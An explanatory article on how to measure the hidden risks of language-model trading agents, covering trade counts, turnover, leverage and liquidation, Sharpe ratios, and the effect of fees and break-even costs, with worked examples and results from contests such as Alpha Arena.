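# Measuring the hidden risks of AI trading agents: trade frequency, drawdowns, costs and trading limits

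## How a trading agent works and what its average return hides

A trading agent is a program that decides on its own what to buy and sell in a financial market and sends the orders. Automated trading is decades old, but the agents that now attract the most attention run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, dates the arrival of these agents to about 2022. By 2026, ordinary customers of several brokers could give such an agent control of a funded account.

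People mostly judge a trading agent by its return, which is the profit over a period divided by the money in the account at the start. An agent that turns $10,000 into $10,600 in a year has returned 6 percent. The same return can come from a thousand small trades with most of their profit lost to fees, or from twenty large trades, one of which lost three times what the agent earned in the whole year. Here, a hidden risk is a risk of loss that the average return and the usual summary figures do not show. Finding it requires the record of the individual trades.

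### From market data to account value

Three kinds of program count as trading agents. A fixed-rule agent follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as buying whenever a price falls 2 percent in a day. A reinforcement-learning agent adjusts its strategy over many practice trades, guided by a numerical reward such as profit. A language-model agent receives instructions and a text description of the market and the account, and produces a decision that other software turns into an order.

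Xia and colleagues point out that earlier machine-learning systems in finance usually stopped at forecasting prices or returns. Language-model agents often handle the whole trading cycle, in which they take in market information, store past experience, reason about a decision, trade, and use the outcome in the next cycle.

DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in early 2026, is an unusually well-documented version of this loop. Users put real ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) into 3,505 accounts, and only the agents could make the ordinary buying and selling decisions. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn. About 12 to 15 times an hour, software collected market data, the agent's current holdings, its recent actions and its owner's latest settings. Owners had five sliders, which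 controlled settings such as trading activity and trade size, and could also write a strategy in plain language. The software compiled all this into a prompt, the text that goes into the model, with an order of precedence for conflicting instructions. The model then had to answer with exactly one action: buy, sell, or observe (do nothing).

The wording and layout of the prompt are part of the agent, so a report that names only the model leaves out part of the agent. Before launch, Barton and colleagues moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the model's written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 percent, with the same model, sentence and market. Other designs split the prompt in two. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez Lira puts each agent's strategy, such as value investing or momentum trading, in a standing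 instruction and supplies the market information separately each round.

A "buy" from the model is only a proposal. In DX Terminal Pro, code outside the model checked whether the token was on the permitted list, whether the account held enough money, and whether the trade stayed within a maximum size and a maximum slippage (the difference between the price an agent expected and the price at which its order was filled). The trade-size slider only influenced the model through the prompt, but the code enforced the maximum trade size, so a proposal that exceeded it could not go through as submitted. Of the transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9 percent settled. This shows that execution was reliable, but it doesn't measure whether the trades were good.

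Suppose an agent has $10,000 in cash and a share costs $50.00. The agent sends a market order for 40 shares, which buys them immediately at the best available price. (A limit order would set the highest price the agent would accept, but might never be filled.) The order fills at $50.02 a share, so slippage costs 80 cents. The broker charges a fee of 5 basis points (bp), or five hundredths of one percent, which comes to $1.00. The agent now has a position of 40 shares and $7,998.20 in cash. At the market price of $50.00, the account is worth $9,998.20, which is $1.80 less than before, although the price has not moved.

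Later the share reaches $50.60 and the agent sells at that price, paying another $1.01. The account ends at $10,021.19. Opening and closing a position is one round trip. This one earned $24.00 from the price change and lost $2.81 to slippage and fees, which left a profit of $21.19. The new balance goes into the next prompt and the loop starts again.

Agents differ widely in how often they make decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, a live benchmark in which agents trade once a day at a fixed time. In DX Terminal Pro, an agent that stayed active throughout went through more than 6,000 turns in three weeks. Many of those turns ended in "observe" rather than a trade, so the agent made fewer trades than decisions.

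### Long, short and leveraged positions

The 40 shares above were a long position, which gains when the price rises, while a short position gains when the price falls. To short a stock, a trader borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Shorting 40 shares at $50 earns $200 if the price drops to $45 and loses $400 if it climbs to $60. A long position bought with the trader's own money can lose at most what it cost, but the loss on a short position has no limit because the price can rise indefinitely.

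Leverage means holding positions worth more than the money in the account. With $2,000 of collateral and leverage of 5, an agent controls a $10,000 position, and a 1 percent move in the price changes its collateral by 5 percent. Crypto exchanges make this easy through perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price, never expire, and allow short positions as readily as long ones. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a median leverage of 5 in a fleet of agents on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, most of them trading simulated money at live prices.

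Lenders and exchanges do not wait until the collateral is gone. When losses have reduced it to a set minimum, the exchange closes the position by force, which traders call liquidation. For a long position with leverage L, on an exchange that requires collateral of at least a fraction m of the position's current value, the fall in price that triggers liquidation is, before fees,

(1/L − m) / (1 − m).

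If m is 1 percent, an agent with leverage of 5 can withstand a price fall of about 19 percent before it is liquidated. With leverage of 20 it can withstand only about 4 percent, and many coins fall that much on an ordinary day. Liquidation also makes the loss final, because the agent loses most or all of its collateral and has no position left to gain from a recovery. An agent that owns its coins outright can hold them until the price recovers, if it does.

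### Return, volatility and the Sharpe ratio

Gross return is the return before the costs of trading and net return is what remains after all of them:

gross return = trading profit before costs / starting account value

net return = (trading profit before costs − costs) / starting account value

The owner can withdraw only the return left after trading costs. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 47 were reported with explicit transaction costs. For the other 33, readers can't reliably tell how much of the published profit would remain after fees.

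Volatility describes how widely returns scatter around their average, and the usual measure is the standard deviation. Take the return of each day, subtract the average daily return, square the differences, add them up, divide by the number of days minus one, and take the square root:

σ = √[ Σ(rₜ − r̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here rₜ is the return on day t, r̄ is the average daily return and n is the number of days. An account that gains 0.02 percent every day has zero volatility. An account that alternates between gaining 2.02 percent and losing 1.98 percent has the same average daily return but a volatility of about 2 percent a day.

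The Sharpe ratio combines the two quantities. It divides the average return above the risk-free rate (what the money would have earned in, say, short-term government bills) by the standard deviation of the returns:

Sharpe ratio = (r̄ − r_f) / σ

Suppose an account gains 0.05 percent on an average day, the risk-free rate is 0.01 percent a day and daily volatility is 1 percent. The daily Sharpe ratio is then 0.04. Analysts normally annualize it by multiplying by the square root of the number of trading days in a year. With 252 trading days, the annual ratio is about 0.63. Crypto markets never close, so their multiplier is the square root of 365. The conversion assumes that one day's return does not influence the next day's.

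A higher Sharpe ratio means more return per unit of fluctuation, so it is a better measure than return alone, although it can still be high for an agent that has not yet had one of its rare large losses. It is also often the headline result in research on trading agents. *The Alpha Illusion* (Ye et al., 2026), quoted by the finance blog harbourfrontquant in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, complains that abstracts and talks repeat Sharpe ratios from short test periods as if they settled whether an agent is ready for real money.

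### Who lets agents trade real money

Several retail brokers began letting AI agents trade for their customers in 2026. Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on May 27. The customer puts money into a separate account, connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, and gets a notification for every trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read data from all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate account. One sample instruction on the same page is to buy $100 of a stock every time it drops 2 percent or more in a day, which is a fixed rule written in English.

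At first the agents could place only "long equities orders", according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, so they could buy stocks and sell what they held but not go short. They can now also trade options and crypto, according to the comparison site Finder. Customers can now also build an agent inside the Robinhood app, where the broker asks them to approve each trade unless they switch that off. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists continuous and scheduled trading for these agents as "coming soon". An outside agent can already trade without confirmation if it has permission to do so.

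Agent accounts still hold a small share of Robinhood's customer assets. On the company's October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said they held more than $250 million, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06 percent of the nearly $400 billion Robinhood held for its customers. Tenev also said growth in use and trading was accelerating.

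Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) compared the five companies' disclosures and found that every company leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Insurance on US brokerage accounts replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover losses from an agent's bad purchases. Because customers bear these losses themselves, they have a practical reason to measure an agent's risk before funding it.

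Crypto platforms give agents more freedom, with leverage and round-the-clock trading. Agents on DX Terminal Pro traded about $20 million in three weeks, and the run ended two months before Robinhood's launch. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a live contest in which six leading models each received $10,000 and the same prompt, with numerical market data as their only input.

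Large institutions are more reserved. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious stake in that answer. The more favourable case that Mannix (2026), in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*, reported in April was for agents that help human managers analyse investments and risks, a much smaller step than letting them trade. It is hard to say how far banks have gone. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise being sceptical of claims of AI adoption, since there is no clear definition of it and no agreed way to measure the return on the investment.

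### Two agents with the same return

Agents A and B are invented, with round numbers to make the sums easy to check. Each starts the year with $10,000 and ends it with $10,600. Each pays 5 basis points (0.05%) of a position's value to open it and the same rate to close it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips in the year | 1,000 | 20 |
| Size of each position | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Gross profit | $2,600 | $800 |
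| Trading costs | $2,000 | $200 |
| Net profit | $600 | $600 |
| Net return | 6% | 6% |
| Results of single trades | standard deviation of $20 | 16 gains of $200, three losses of $200, one loss of $1,800 |

Agent A makes about four trades per trading day and earns very little on each. Each trade costs $2, and the agent's profit depends on that cost staying the same. Agent B trades less than twice a month and puts an amount equal to its whole starting account into every position. It makes money on 16 of its 20 trades, and its result for the year depends heavily on how often it takes a loss like the $1,800 one. The two agents would tie in a ranking by return, but their owners face quite different risks.

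The gains and losses listed for B are before costs. A's standard deviation is the same before and after costs, because subtracting the same $2 from every result lowers the average without changing the spread.

Each agent keeps its position size constant all year and doesn't reinvest its profits. A's thousandth trade is $2,000, like its first, so the result for the year is the sum of the results of single trades. Real agents often scale their positions with the account, but doing that here would mix the effect of changing position sizes into every comparison. If B's large loss comes early, its account drops below $10,000 and it has to borrow a little to keep its positions at full size. The example ignores the interest on that loan.

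## Counting trades: frequency, turnover and holding time

Agent A made 1,000 trades in its year and Agent B made 20. These numbers are comparable because both are counts of round trips. Published figures for real agents often come without a definition of what was counted, and a single day of trading can produce several different totals depending on the definition.

### What counts as a trade

The earlier agent bought 40 shares at about $50 and sold them at $50.60. If it makes a decision every five minutes during a US trading day of six and a half hours, it makes 78 decisions. Two of them lead to orders, one to buy and one to sell. No single seller offers 40 shares, so the exchange fills the buy order in two parts, 25 shares and then 15. It fills the sell order in three parts, each with a different buyer. The day's record contains 78 decisions, two orders, five fills and one round trip. A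 paper could report any of the last three totals as "the number of trades".

Round trips are usually the best unit for judging performance, because each one has its own profit or loss. Counting them requires a rule for partial sales. If an agent sells 20 of its 40 shares at noon and the rest at three o'clock, some software records one round trip and some records two. A simple rule is to start a round trip when the agent opens a position and end it when that position is fully closed.

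The share of decisions that lead to no order is also useful. In the example it is 76 out of 78, or 97 percent, which is close to the shares seen in practice. Barton and colleagues count 7.5 million model calls and about 300,000 transactions in DX Terminal Pro, so about 96 percent of the calls led to no transaction. Their later fleet on Hyperliquid took 231,638 turns and produced 14,596 fills. Even if every fill came from a different turn, about 94 percent of the turns ended without one. A high share may mean that an agent is patient, but it can also mean that the agent is holding a position while its loss grows.

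One round trip from Alpha Arena shows how much the counts can differ. On October 19, 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20x leverage. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the model then chose to hold the position in 443 consecutive evaluations over almost 16 hours. When the price reached its target of $111,000, a preset instruction closed the position without a new decision by the model.

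### Turnover and holding time

A trade count leaves out the size of the trades. Turnover includes it:

turnover = total value of positions opened / average account value

For a short position, the value is the amount the agent sold to open it. Agent A opened 1,000 positions of $2,000 each, for a total of $2 million, or 200 times its $10,000 capital. Agent B opened 20 positions of $10,000 each, for a total of $200,000, or 20 times its capital. Both accounts grew a little, so dividing by their true average value would change these results slightly. A made 50 times as many trades as B but had only 10 times the turnover. If A's positions had been $200 each, the two agents would have had the same turnover.

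Leverage can make the number of trades even less informative. Claude's bitcoin position was worth about $67,000 in an account of about $10,300, so this one trade had a turnover of 6.5. Three trades like it would nearly match B's turnover for the whole year.

Holding time is the time between opening a position and closing it. The median is the better summary, since a few very long trades can distort the average: trades of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 300 hours average 61 hours but have a median of 2. The average is still useful for a different calculation. If larger positions get proportionally more weight in it, then

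average value of open positions / average account value = turnover × average holding time / length of the period

Suppose A held each position for one trading day and B held each for ten. In a year of 252 trading days, A would have 200 × 1/252, or 79 percent, of its capital in the market on average. B would have 20 × 10/252, which is also 79 percent. The two agents would have the same average market exposure, although A traded ten times as much value.

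An agent that sells its winners quickly and never closes its losers will have a short median holding time if the calculation leaves out open positions. Barton and colleagues warn that counting only closed positions cuts off half of the position histories in their data. The number and age of open positions should therefore appear next to the median.

The same researchers compared the Hyperliquid fleet with human retail traders on the exchange over four days in August 2026. The median holding times were almost identical, 2.05 hours for the agents and 2.18 hours for the humans, but the agents made money on 41 percent of their round trips and the humans on 50 percent. Within the fleet, positions that lasted more than a day had a median return of +0.23 percent, against −0.15 percent for those that lasted less than an hour. Some of this difference probably comes from stop-losses, which are instructions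 to close a position once it has lost a certain amount. Many agents set them, and they close bad positions early while good ones stay open, so the difference doesn't by itself show that agents should hold for longer.

### Alpha Arena's first season

Nof1, the US company behind Alpha Arena, ran the first season from October 18 to November 3, 2025. The six models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies with real money. Every two to three minutes, a model could open a long or short position, hold, or close, so each made very roughly 8,000 to 12,000 decisions. Because models could not add to a position or close part of one, every completed trade was a full round trip, which makes these trade counts less ambiguous than most.

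In Nof1's early test runs, the agents traded too often and took quick, tiny gains that fees erased, so trading costs dominated the overall result. Before the season began, Nof1 changed the prompt to require an exit plan for every position, with a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition that would cancel the plan. It also encouraged fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. The season's trade counts partly reflect these instructions, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would trade without them.

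Only some of these changes address the problem of fees. At 5 basis points a side, the price has to move about 0.1 percent in the agent's favour to cover the fees on a round trip, whether the position is worth $2,000 or $40,000. Waiting for a bigger price move therefore helps, but taking a bigger position doesn't. Leverage lets an agent pay larger fees and take larger losses on the same account. Tying position size to confidence is doubtful too, because in Nof1's own runs Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, with no apparent connection to how well they traded.

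| Model | Final balance | Return | Completed trades | Fees by October 31 | Leverage, October 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | +22% | 43 | $1,565 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | 41 | $568 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −31% | 38 | $482 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45% | – | $329 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −57% | 238 | $1,284 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −63% | – | $498 | 17.2 |

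The balances are calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, which also gives the trade counts for Claude and Gemini. Qwen's count comes from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and DeepSeek's from Liana's *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (2025). The fees and leverage come from Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* and date from three days before the contest ended. The reported results differ for the four losing models. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which relies on figures shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, gives Claude only $5,799 and puts Gemini ahead of Grok. ForkLog also noted that the contest's website showed worse figures than the founder's. The table uses the Protos amounts because Sina's percentages match them.

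The final balances depended heavily on the closing date. DeepSeek's account stood above $23,000 on October 27, according to AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025), but finished a week later with a gain of less than $500.

The trade count is misleading here because Qwen made fewer trades than Gemini but, judging by fees, traded more value. By the end, according to Protos, Qwen had paid $1,654 in fees on its 43 trades and Gemini $1,331 on its 238. That is about $38 a trade for Qwen and less than $6 for Gemini. If both paid the same rate, Qwen's average position was about seven times as large. At an assumed fee of 5 basis points to open a position and another 5 to close it, Qwen opened positions worth a total of about $1.65 million and Gemini about $1.33 million, or 165 and 133 times their starting balances in 17 days.

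Turnover also depends on which account balance is used as the denominator. Gemini was below its starting balance for almost the whole season. If its account averaged $5,000, for example, its turnover was about 266, well above Qwen's. Qwen traded more in total value, but Gemini probably traded more relative to the money it had left.

### Stocks, four sets of rules and eight models

Nof1 started a second round, Season 1.5, on November 20, 2025, with a total of $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Eight models each entered four contests, with $10,000 per contest. They traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks such as Nvidia and Tesla, and one that tracked the Nasdaq index. These tokens aren't shares and can be harder to trade at a fair price.

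Sina describes the four sets of rules. The baseline had no extra constraints, "Monk Mode" required strict stop-losses, "Situational Awareness" gave the models their rivals' account values and rankings, and "Max Leverage" loosened the limit on borrowing.

The results were worse than in the first season. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor reports that the accounts together lost about a third of their money in two weeks, and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of about 35 percent in the contest where models could see their rivals. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Across all four contests Grok 4.20 gained between 10 and 12 percent, and Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading* describes it as reportedly the only model with an overall profit.

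It isn't clear that restraint explains this result, because 158 trades in two weeks is about 11 a day, not far from the 14 a day Gemini made while losing more than half its money in the first season. Sina also points out that it's unclear whether Grok traded less because it could see the other models' results or for some unrelated reason. We also can't tell from the published totals whether a "trade" in these contests was a fill or a round trip, and for a total of 1,418 trades the difference could be large.

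Season 2 of Alpha Arena had not begun by late November 2026. According to Sina, Nof1 plans to use it to test its own models over a longer period, with web search and longer reasoning. Until it runs, Alpha Arena has no results for models released in the past year.

### Ten models trading currencies

A Hong Kong trial called Agentic Trader tested somewhat newer models for longer. It began in April, and a laboratory led by Jack Jiang reports on the first six weeks in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), published on July 14. Ten models each started with $100,000 and the same tools, leverage settings and live market data. They could trade major currency pairs, the S&P stock index and precious metals, and the researchers didn't prescribe a strategy.

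Qwen3.5 Plus earned the most, 9.9 percent, followed by a group that included Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite. GLM and GPT-5.4 ended near break-even. MiniMax and Claude Opus 4.6 lost substantially, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with a loss of 15.1 percent. (One passage in the release instead gives Kimi the strongest return, but this conflicts with the published return figures.)

HKU Business School reports the trade counts in broad bands:

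| Trades in six weeks | Models | Results |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek had the largest loss of all; Claude lost substantially |
| 500 to 800 | Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5, Seed-2.0-Lite | The three strongest returns |
| About 200 | Grok-4.1 Fast | Outside the top three |

The middle band did best, so the trial doesn't show that fewer trades are always better. The top band also took more risk. DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns (falls from an earlier peak in the account), while Kimi managed its risk more carefully. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and had limited gains and fluctuations. DeepSeek's poor result could have come from trading too often, borrowing too much or making bad choices.

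### Do more trades cause worse results?

There is good evidence that frequent trading is expensive for human investors. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Each year, the average household earned 16.4 percent and replaced about three quarters of its portfolio. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year after costs, while the fifth that traded least earned 18.5 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent.

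The study's most persuasive finding is that frequent and infrequent traders earned about the same returns before costs. The active households chose stocks about as well as the others, but they paid for many more trades at a time when a typical round trip cost around 4 percent in commissions and spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices). Trading is far cheaper now, but agents can trade far more. Agent A pays only 0.1 percent per round trip, but its turnover is more than 250 times that of the average household, so its costs for the year add up to 20 percent of its starting capital.

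The AI contests can't support a similar conclusion. They have six to ten models rather than tens of thousands of households, and mostly report only the result after costs. In Alpha Arena's first season, the trade counts of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen were within five of each other, but their returns were spread over 53 percentage points. Liana credits Qwen's win to its low-frequency approach and says it traded least of all the models, but Claude traded less and lost 31 percent. Grok had paid the lowest fees by October 31 and still lost 45 percent. Even for Gemini, the most active model, fees made up less than a quarter of the loss.

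Chance alone could have produced differences this large. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated an agent that traded the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. Around October 27, when the best models had doubled their money, random trading did as well as the leader in about 10 percent of the simulations. The models' final results also fell within the range that random trading produced. Agents with no skill can end up this far apart while trading at the same frequency, so a gap between two models may not come from a difference in how often they trade.

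Losses can also cause trades. When a stop-loss closes a position, the agent will often use the freed money to open another, so a bad week by itself raises the trade count. The same model can trade at very different rates. Qwen made about 2.5 trades a day in the first season and about 100 a day in one of the stock contests, but the market and the instructions had changed, and possibly the counting method too.

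Most agents in these contests lose money, so almost any common habit can look harmful. ThinkAdvisor cites a count by the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 public trading contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Overtrading is common among the losers and is a plausible cause of their losses, but a fair test would also have to measure how common it is among similar agents that did well, and there are very few of those.

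Newer models are no easier to compare. In June 2026, Barton and colleagues gave three of them, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 market situations saved from the Hyperliquid fleet and measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best achievable result. The shortfalls ranged from 263.3 to 264.4 basis points, a difference much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. In a separate test, the researchers made the models trade in every situation and repeated each one three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35 percent of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in roughly 90 to 95 percent. These were replays of past situations, so they can't show what the models would have earned, but they suggest that the same model could make quite different trades in a second run of the same contest.

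An experiment could isolate the effect of trading frequency by running many copies of one model with the same leverage, in the same market and over the same weeks, and randomly assigning how often each copy may trade. Comparing returns before and after costs would show whether the copies that traded more chose worse trades or only paid more in trading costs. Alpha Arena's stock contests kept the models and the market the same across four sets of rules, but none of the four changed trading frequency alone.

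## Fees, spreads and other costs of trading

Agent A earns $2,600 before costs and $600 after them. The example combines all of A's costs into a single rate of 5 basis points, charged each time it opens or closes a position. Real agents pay several separate costs. Most grow in line with the value traded, but market impact grows faster, funding depends on how long a position stays open, and language model fees depend on how often the software calls the model.

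### What an agent pays for

A commission is the fee that a broker or exchange charges for filling an order. It can be a percentage of the order's value or a flat amount, and a flat fee is a much larger percentage of a small order than of a large one. Qu and Chen (2026) connected the agents in *CLQT*, a benchmark for agents that manage stock portfolios, to a broker's practice account and found a commission of about $1 per fill. That is 0.05 bp of a $200,000 order, but it would be 5 bp of one of Agent A's $2,000 orders, which equals the example's total allowance for all costs.

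Agents also pay the bid-ask spread. Suppose buyers are offering at most $49.98 for a share and sellers will accept no less than $50.02. An agent that buys with a market order pays $50.02, and if it sold immediately it would get $49.98. It would lose 4 cents a share on the round trip, or half the spread (2 cents, about 4 bp) on each side. Trading therefore costs money even at a broker that charges no commission. An agent can avoid paying the spread by using a limit order, but a limit order to buy tends to fill when the price is falling, and the agent misses the trade if the price rises instead.

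Slippage can overlap with the spread because it is measured from the price the agent expected. The agent that bought 40 shares at $50.02 had expected $50.00, and those 2 cents could have been half the spread. A cost estimate that includes both slippage and the spread has to use a consistent reference price, or it may count the same 2 cents twice.

The rest of slippage comes mostly from delay. A language model can take seconds or minutes to answer, and the price moves in the meantime. If these moves had nothing to do with the agent's decisions, they would roughly cancel out over many trades. But an agent that buys on good news competes with faster traders who have seen the same news, so the price is more likely to have risen than fallen by the time its order arrives.

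Market impact is the price change that the order itself causes. A large buy order uses up the cheapest offers and then fills at higher prices. A common estimate is the square-root rule:

impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / D)

Here σ is the asset's daily volatility, Q is the value of the order, D is the value of a normal day's trading in the asset, and Y is a constant, usually close to 1. An informal argument for the square root is that a dealer who takes the other side of the order needs a time proportional to Q/D to close the position. Over a time t, the price typically moves by about σ√t, so the dealer wants a price that is better by roughly that amount to compensate for the risk.

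In a stock with 2 percent daily volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, the rule gives an impact of 0.3 bp for A's $2,000 orders and 0.6 bp for B's $10,000 orders. Both are negligible, though the rule is only a rough guide for orders this small. In a small crypto token with 10 percent daily volatility and $1 million of daily trading, a $10,000 order would have an impact of about 100 bp.

Holding a position can also cost money. A short seller pays a fee to borrow shares, and an agent that buys stocks with borrowed money pays interest. In crypto perpetual futures, traders on one side of the market make regular funding payments to traders on the other to keep the contract's price close to the coin's. When the contract trades above the coin's price, the long side usually pays.

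Suppose the funding rate is 0.01 percent every eight hours and an agent holds a $10,000 long position with $2,000 of collateral. The agent pays $1 every eight hours, or 0.15 percent of its collateral a day. After 80 hours it has paid $10 in funding, the same as the fees for opening and closing the position at 5 bp a side. An agent that reduces its trading fees by holding positions for longer may therefore lose part of the saving to funding.

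The last cost is the price of running the model:

yearly model cost = decisions per year × model calls per decision × price per call

An agent that decides every five minutes of the US trading day makes 19,656 decisions a year. At one call per decision and one cent per call, it would cost $197 a year to run. That is a third of Agent A's profit, but it would hardly matter to an account of $1 million, since the cost doesn't rise with account size.

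Some designs need many more calls. *TradingAgents* (2024) describes a system that divides the work among language-model analysts, researchers, traders and risk managers. Each prediction took 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls, so its developers limited their test to three months. Failed answers also add to the cost. In one of Qu and Chen's setups, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more reasoning than any other model they tested, largely because it kept giving answers in the wrong format and having to retry.

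### Break-even cost and fee exposure

Commission, spread and ordinary slippage are all roughly proportional to traded value, so a single rate can stand for the three of them. If G is the gross profit, V is the total traded value (openings and closings both count) and c is the cost per side, then

net profit = G − c × V

The break-even cost is the value of c at which the net profit is zero:

break-even cost = G / V

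Agent A opens and closes $2 million of positions in the year, so V is about $4 million. Its break-even cost is $2,600 / $4,000,000, or 6.5 bp per side. Agent B trades $400,000 in total, and its break-even cost is $800 / $400,000, or 20 bp per side.

The number of trades cancels out of this calculation. A trades $4,000 in an average round trip and earns $2.60, while B trades $20,000 and earns $40. An agent that traded as often as A and in the same amounts, but earned $8 per round trip, would have the same break-even cost as B. Frequent trading is dangerous for A because its average gain per round trip is so small.

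| Cost per side | A's net profit | B's net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bp | $2,600 | $800 |
| 5 bp | $600 | $600 |
| 7 bp | −$200 | $520 |
| 10 bp | −$1,400 | $400 |
| 20 bp | −$5,400 | $0 |

Each column falls by a fixed amount for every additional basis point, and that amount is the fee exposure. It is $400 for A and $40 for B, or 4 percent and 0.4 percent of their starting accounts. By the same calculation, Qwen's fee exposure in Alpha Arena's first season was roughly $330 per basis point, almost as much in 17 days as A's in a year.

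Costs take 77 percent of A's gross profit and 25 percent of B's. If costs stay the same, gross profit can fall by 23 percent before A starts to lose money, and by 75 percent before B does. A slightly worse year could therefore wipe out A's profit.

This ratio is easy to compare between accounts of different sizes, but it means little when gross profit is close to zero or negative. One of the fleets that Barton and colleagues studied lost money even at zero fees.

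The model bill is a fixed amount M, so it lowers the whole line without making it steeper, and the break-even cost becomes (G − M) / V. With the $197 bill from above, A's break-even cost falls from 6.5 to 6.0 bp. Xia and colleagues recommend that researchers report the gross profit an agent needs to cover its model and trading costs together.

Market impact is harder to include because c rises with order size. Suppose the owners of A and B each put in $10 million instead of $10,000, and the agents made the same trades at a thousand times the size in the stock with $1 billion of daily trading. By the square-root rule, impact would add about 9 bp per side for A and 20 bp for B. Added to the original 5 bp, this would put both above their break-even costs, and A would lose about $3 million and B about $200,000. A good record on a small account is therefore weak evidence that the same strategy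 would work with much more money.

The formula also assumes that the agent would have made the same trades at any cost. This is reasonable for checking a past record, but an agent told that its fees have doubled may trade less. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend first applying different costs to a fixed list of trades, then running the agent again under any conditions that would change its later decisions.

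### Published results after costs

TradingAgents has become a common reference point for later systems, but Xu and colleagues found no treatment of trading costs in the original paper. The paper reports a three-month test in which the system's highest Sharpe ratio exceeded the range its developers had expected. They considered any ratio above 3 excellent. They checked the calculations and attributed the result to how few pullbacks (temporary falls in value) TradingAgents had during the test.

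They also cite a reproduction from *The Alpha Illusion*, which ran TradingAgents on five stocks over one year. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. If volatility stayed about the same, costs took roughly half of the return above the risk-free rate. Xu and colleagues warn that readers can't rebuild the portfolio's Sharpe ratio from the published results or reconcile all the costs. One year is also too short to estimate either ratio well, though the difference between them is more reliable if both come from the same trades. Costs can't explain why the original result was so much higher, because the reproduction's ratio was only 0.43 before costs.

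Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Agent Architecture*, compared buying and holding with three active trading rules in a small example using ten large US stocks, including Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan. The first rule followed moving averages of prices. The second, which they call an "LLM proxy", used a fixed formula that combined price trends, recent large price jumps and an index of market volatility. The third used the same formula without the price jumps. No language model made any of the decisions, so the example provides evidence about costs but not about how well language models trade.

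For each day, they calculated

net return = gross return − c × turnover

where turnover is the sum of all changes in the portfolio's weights, with purchases and sales both counted. These are the total returns from January 2023 to June 2024:

| Strategy | No costs | 10 bp | 25 bp | Cost at which it only matches buy-and-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 120% | 120% | 120% | – |
| Moving averages | 124% | 110% | 90% | about 3 bp |
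| LLM proxy | 147% | 131% | 108% | about 17 bp |
| Proxy without price jumps | 135% | 116% | 90% | about 8 bp |

The last column is interpolated from the published returns. All three active rules beat buy-and-hold when trading was free, but only the proxy did at 10 bp, and none did at 25 bp. Every rule still made a lot of money at 25 bp, because the ten stocks more than doubled over the period. An ordinary break-even cost, at which profit falls to zero, would therefore have made all three look safe. When the owner could have held the stocks instead, the more useful threshold is the cost at which the agent stops beating buy-and-hold.

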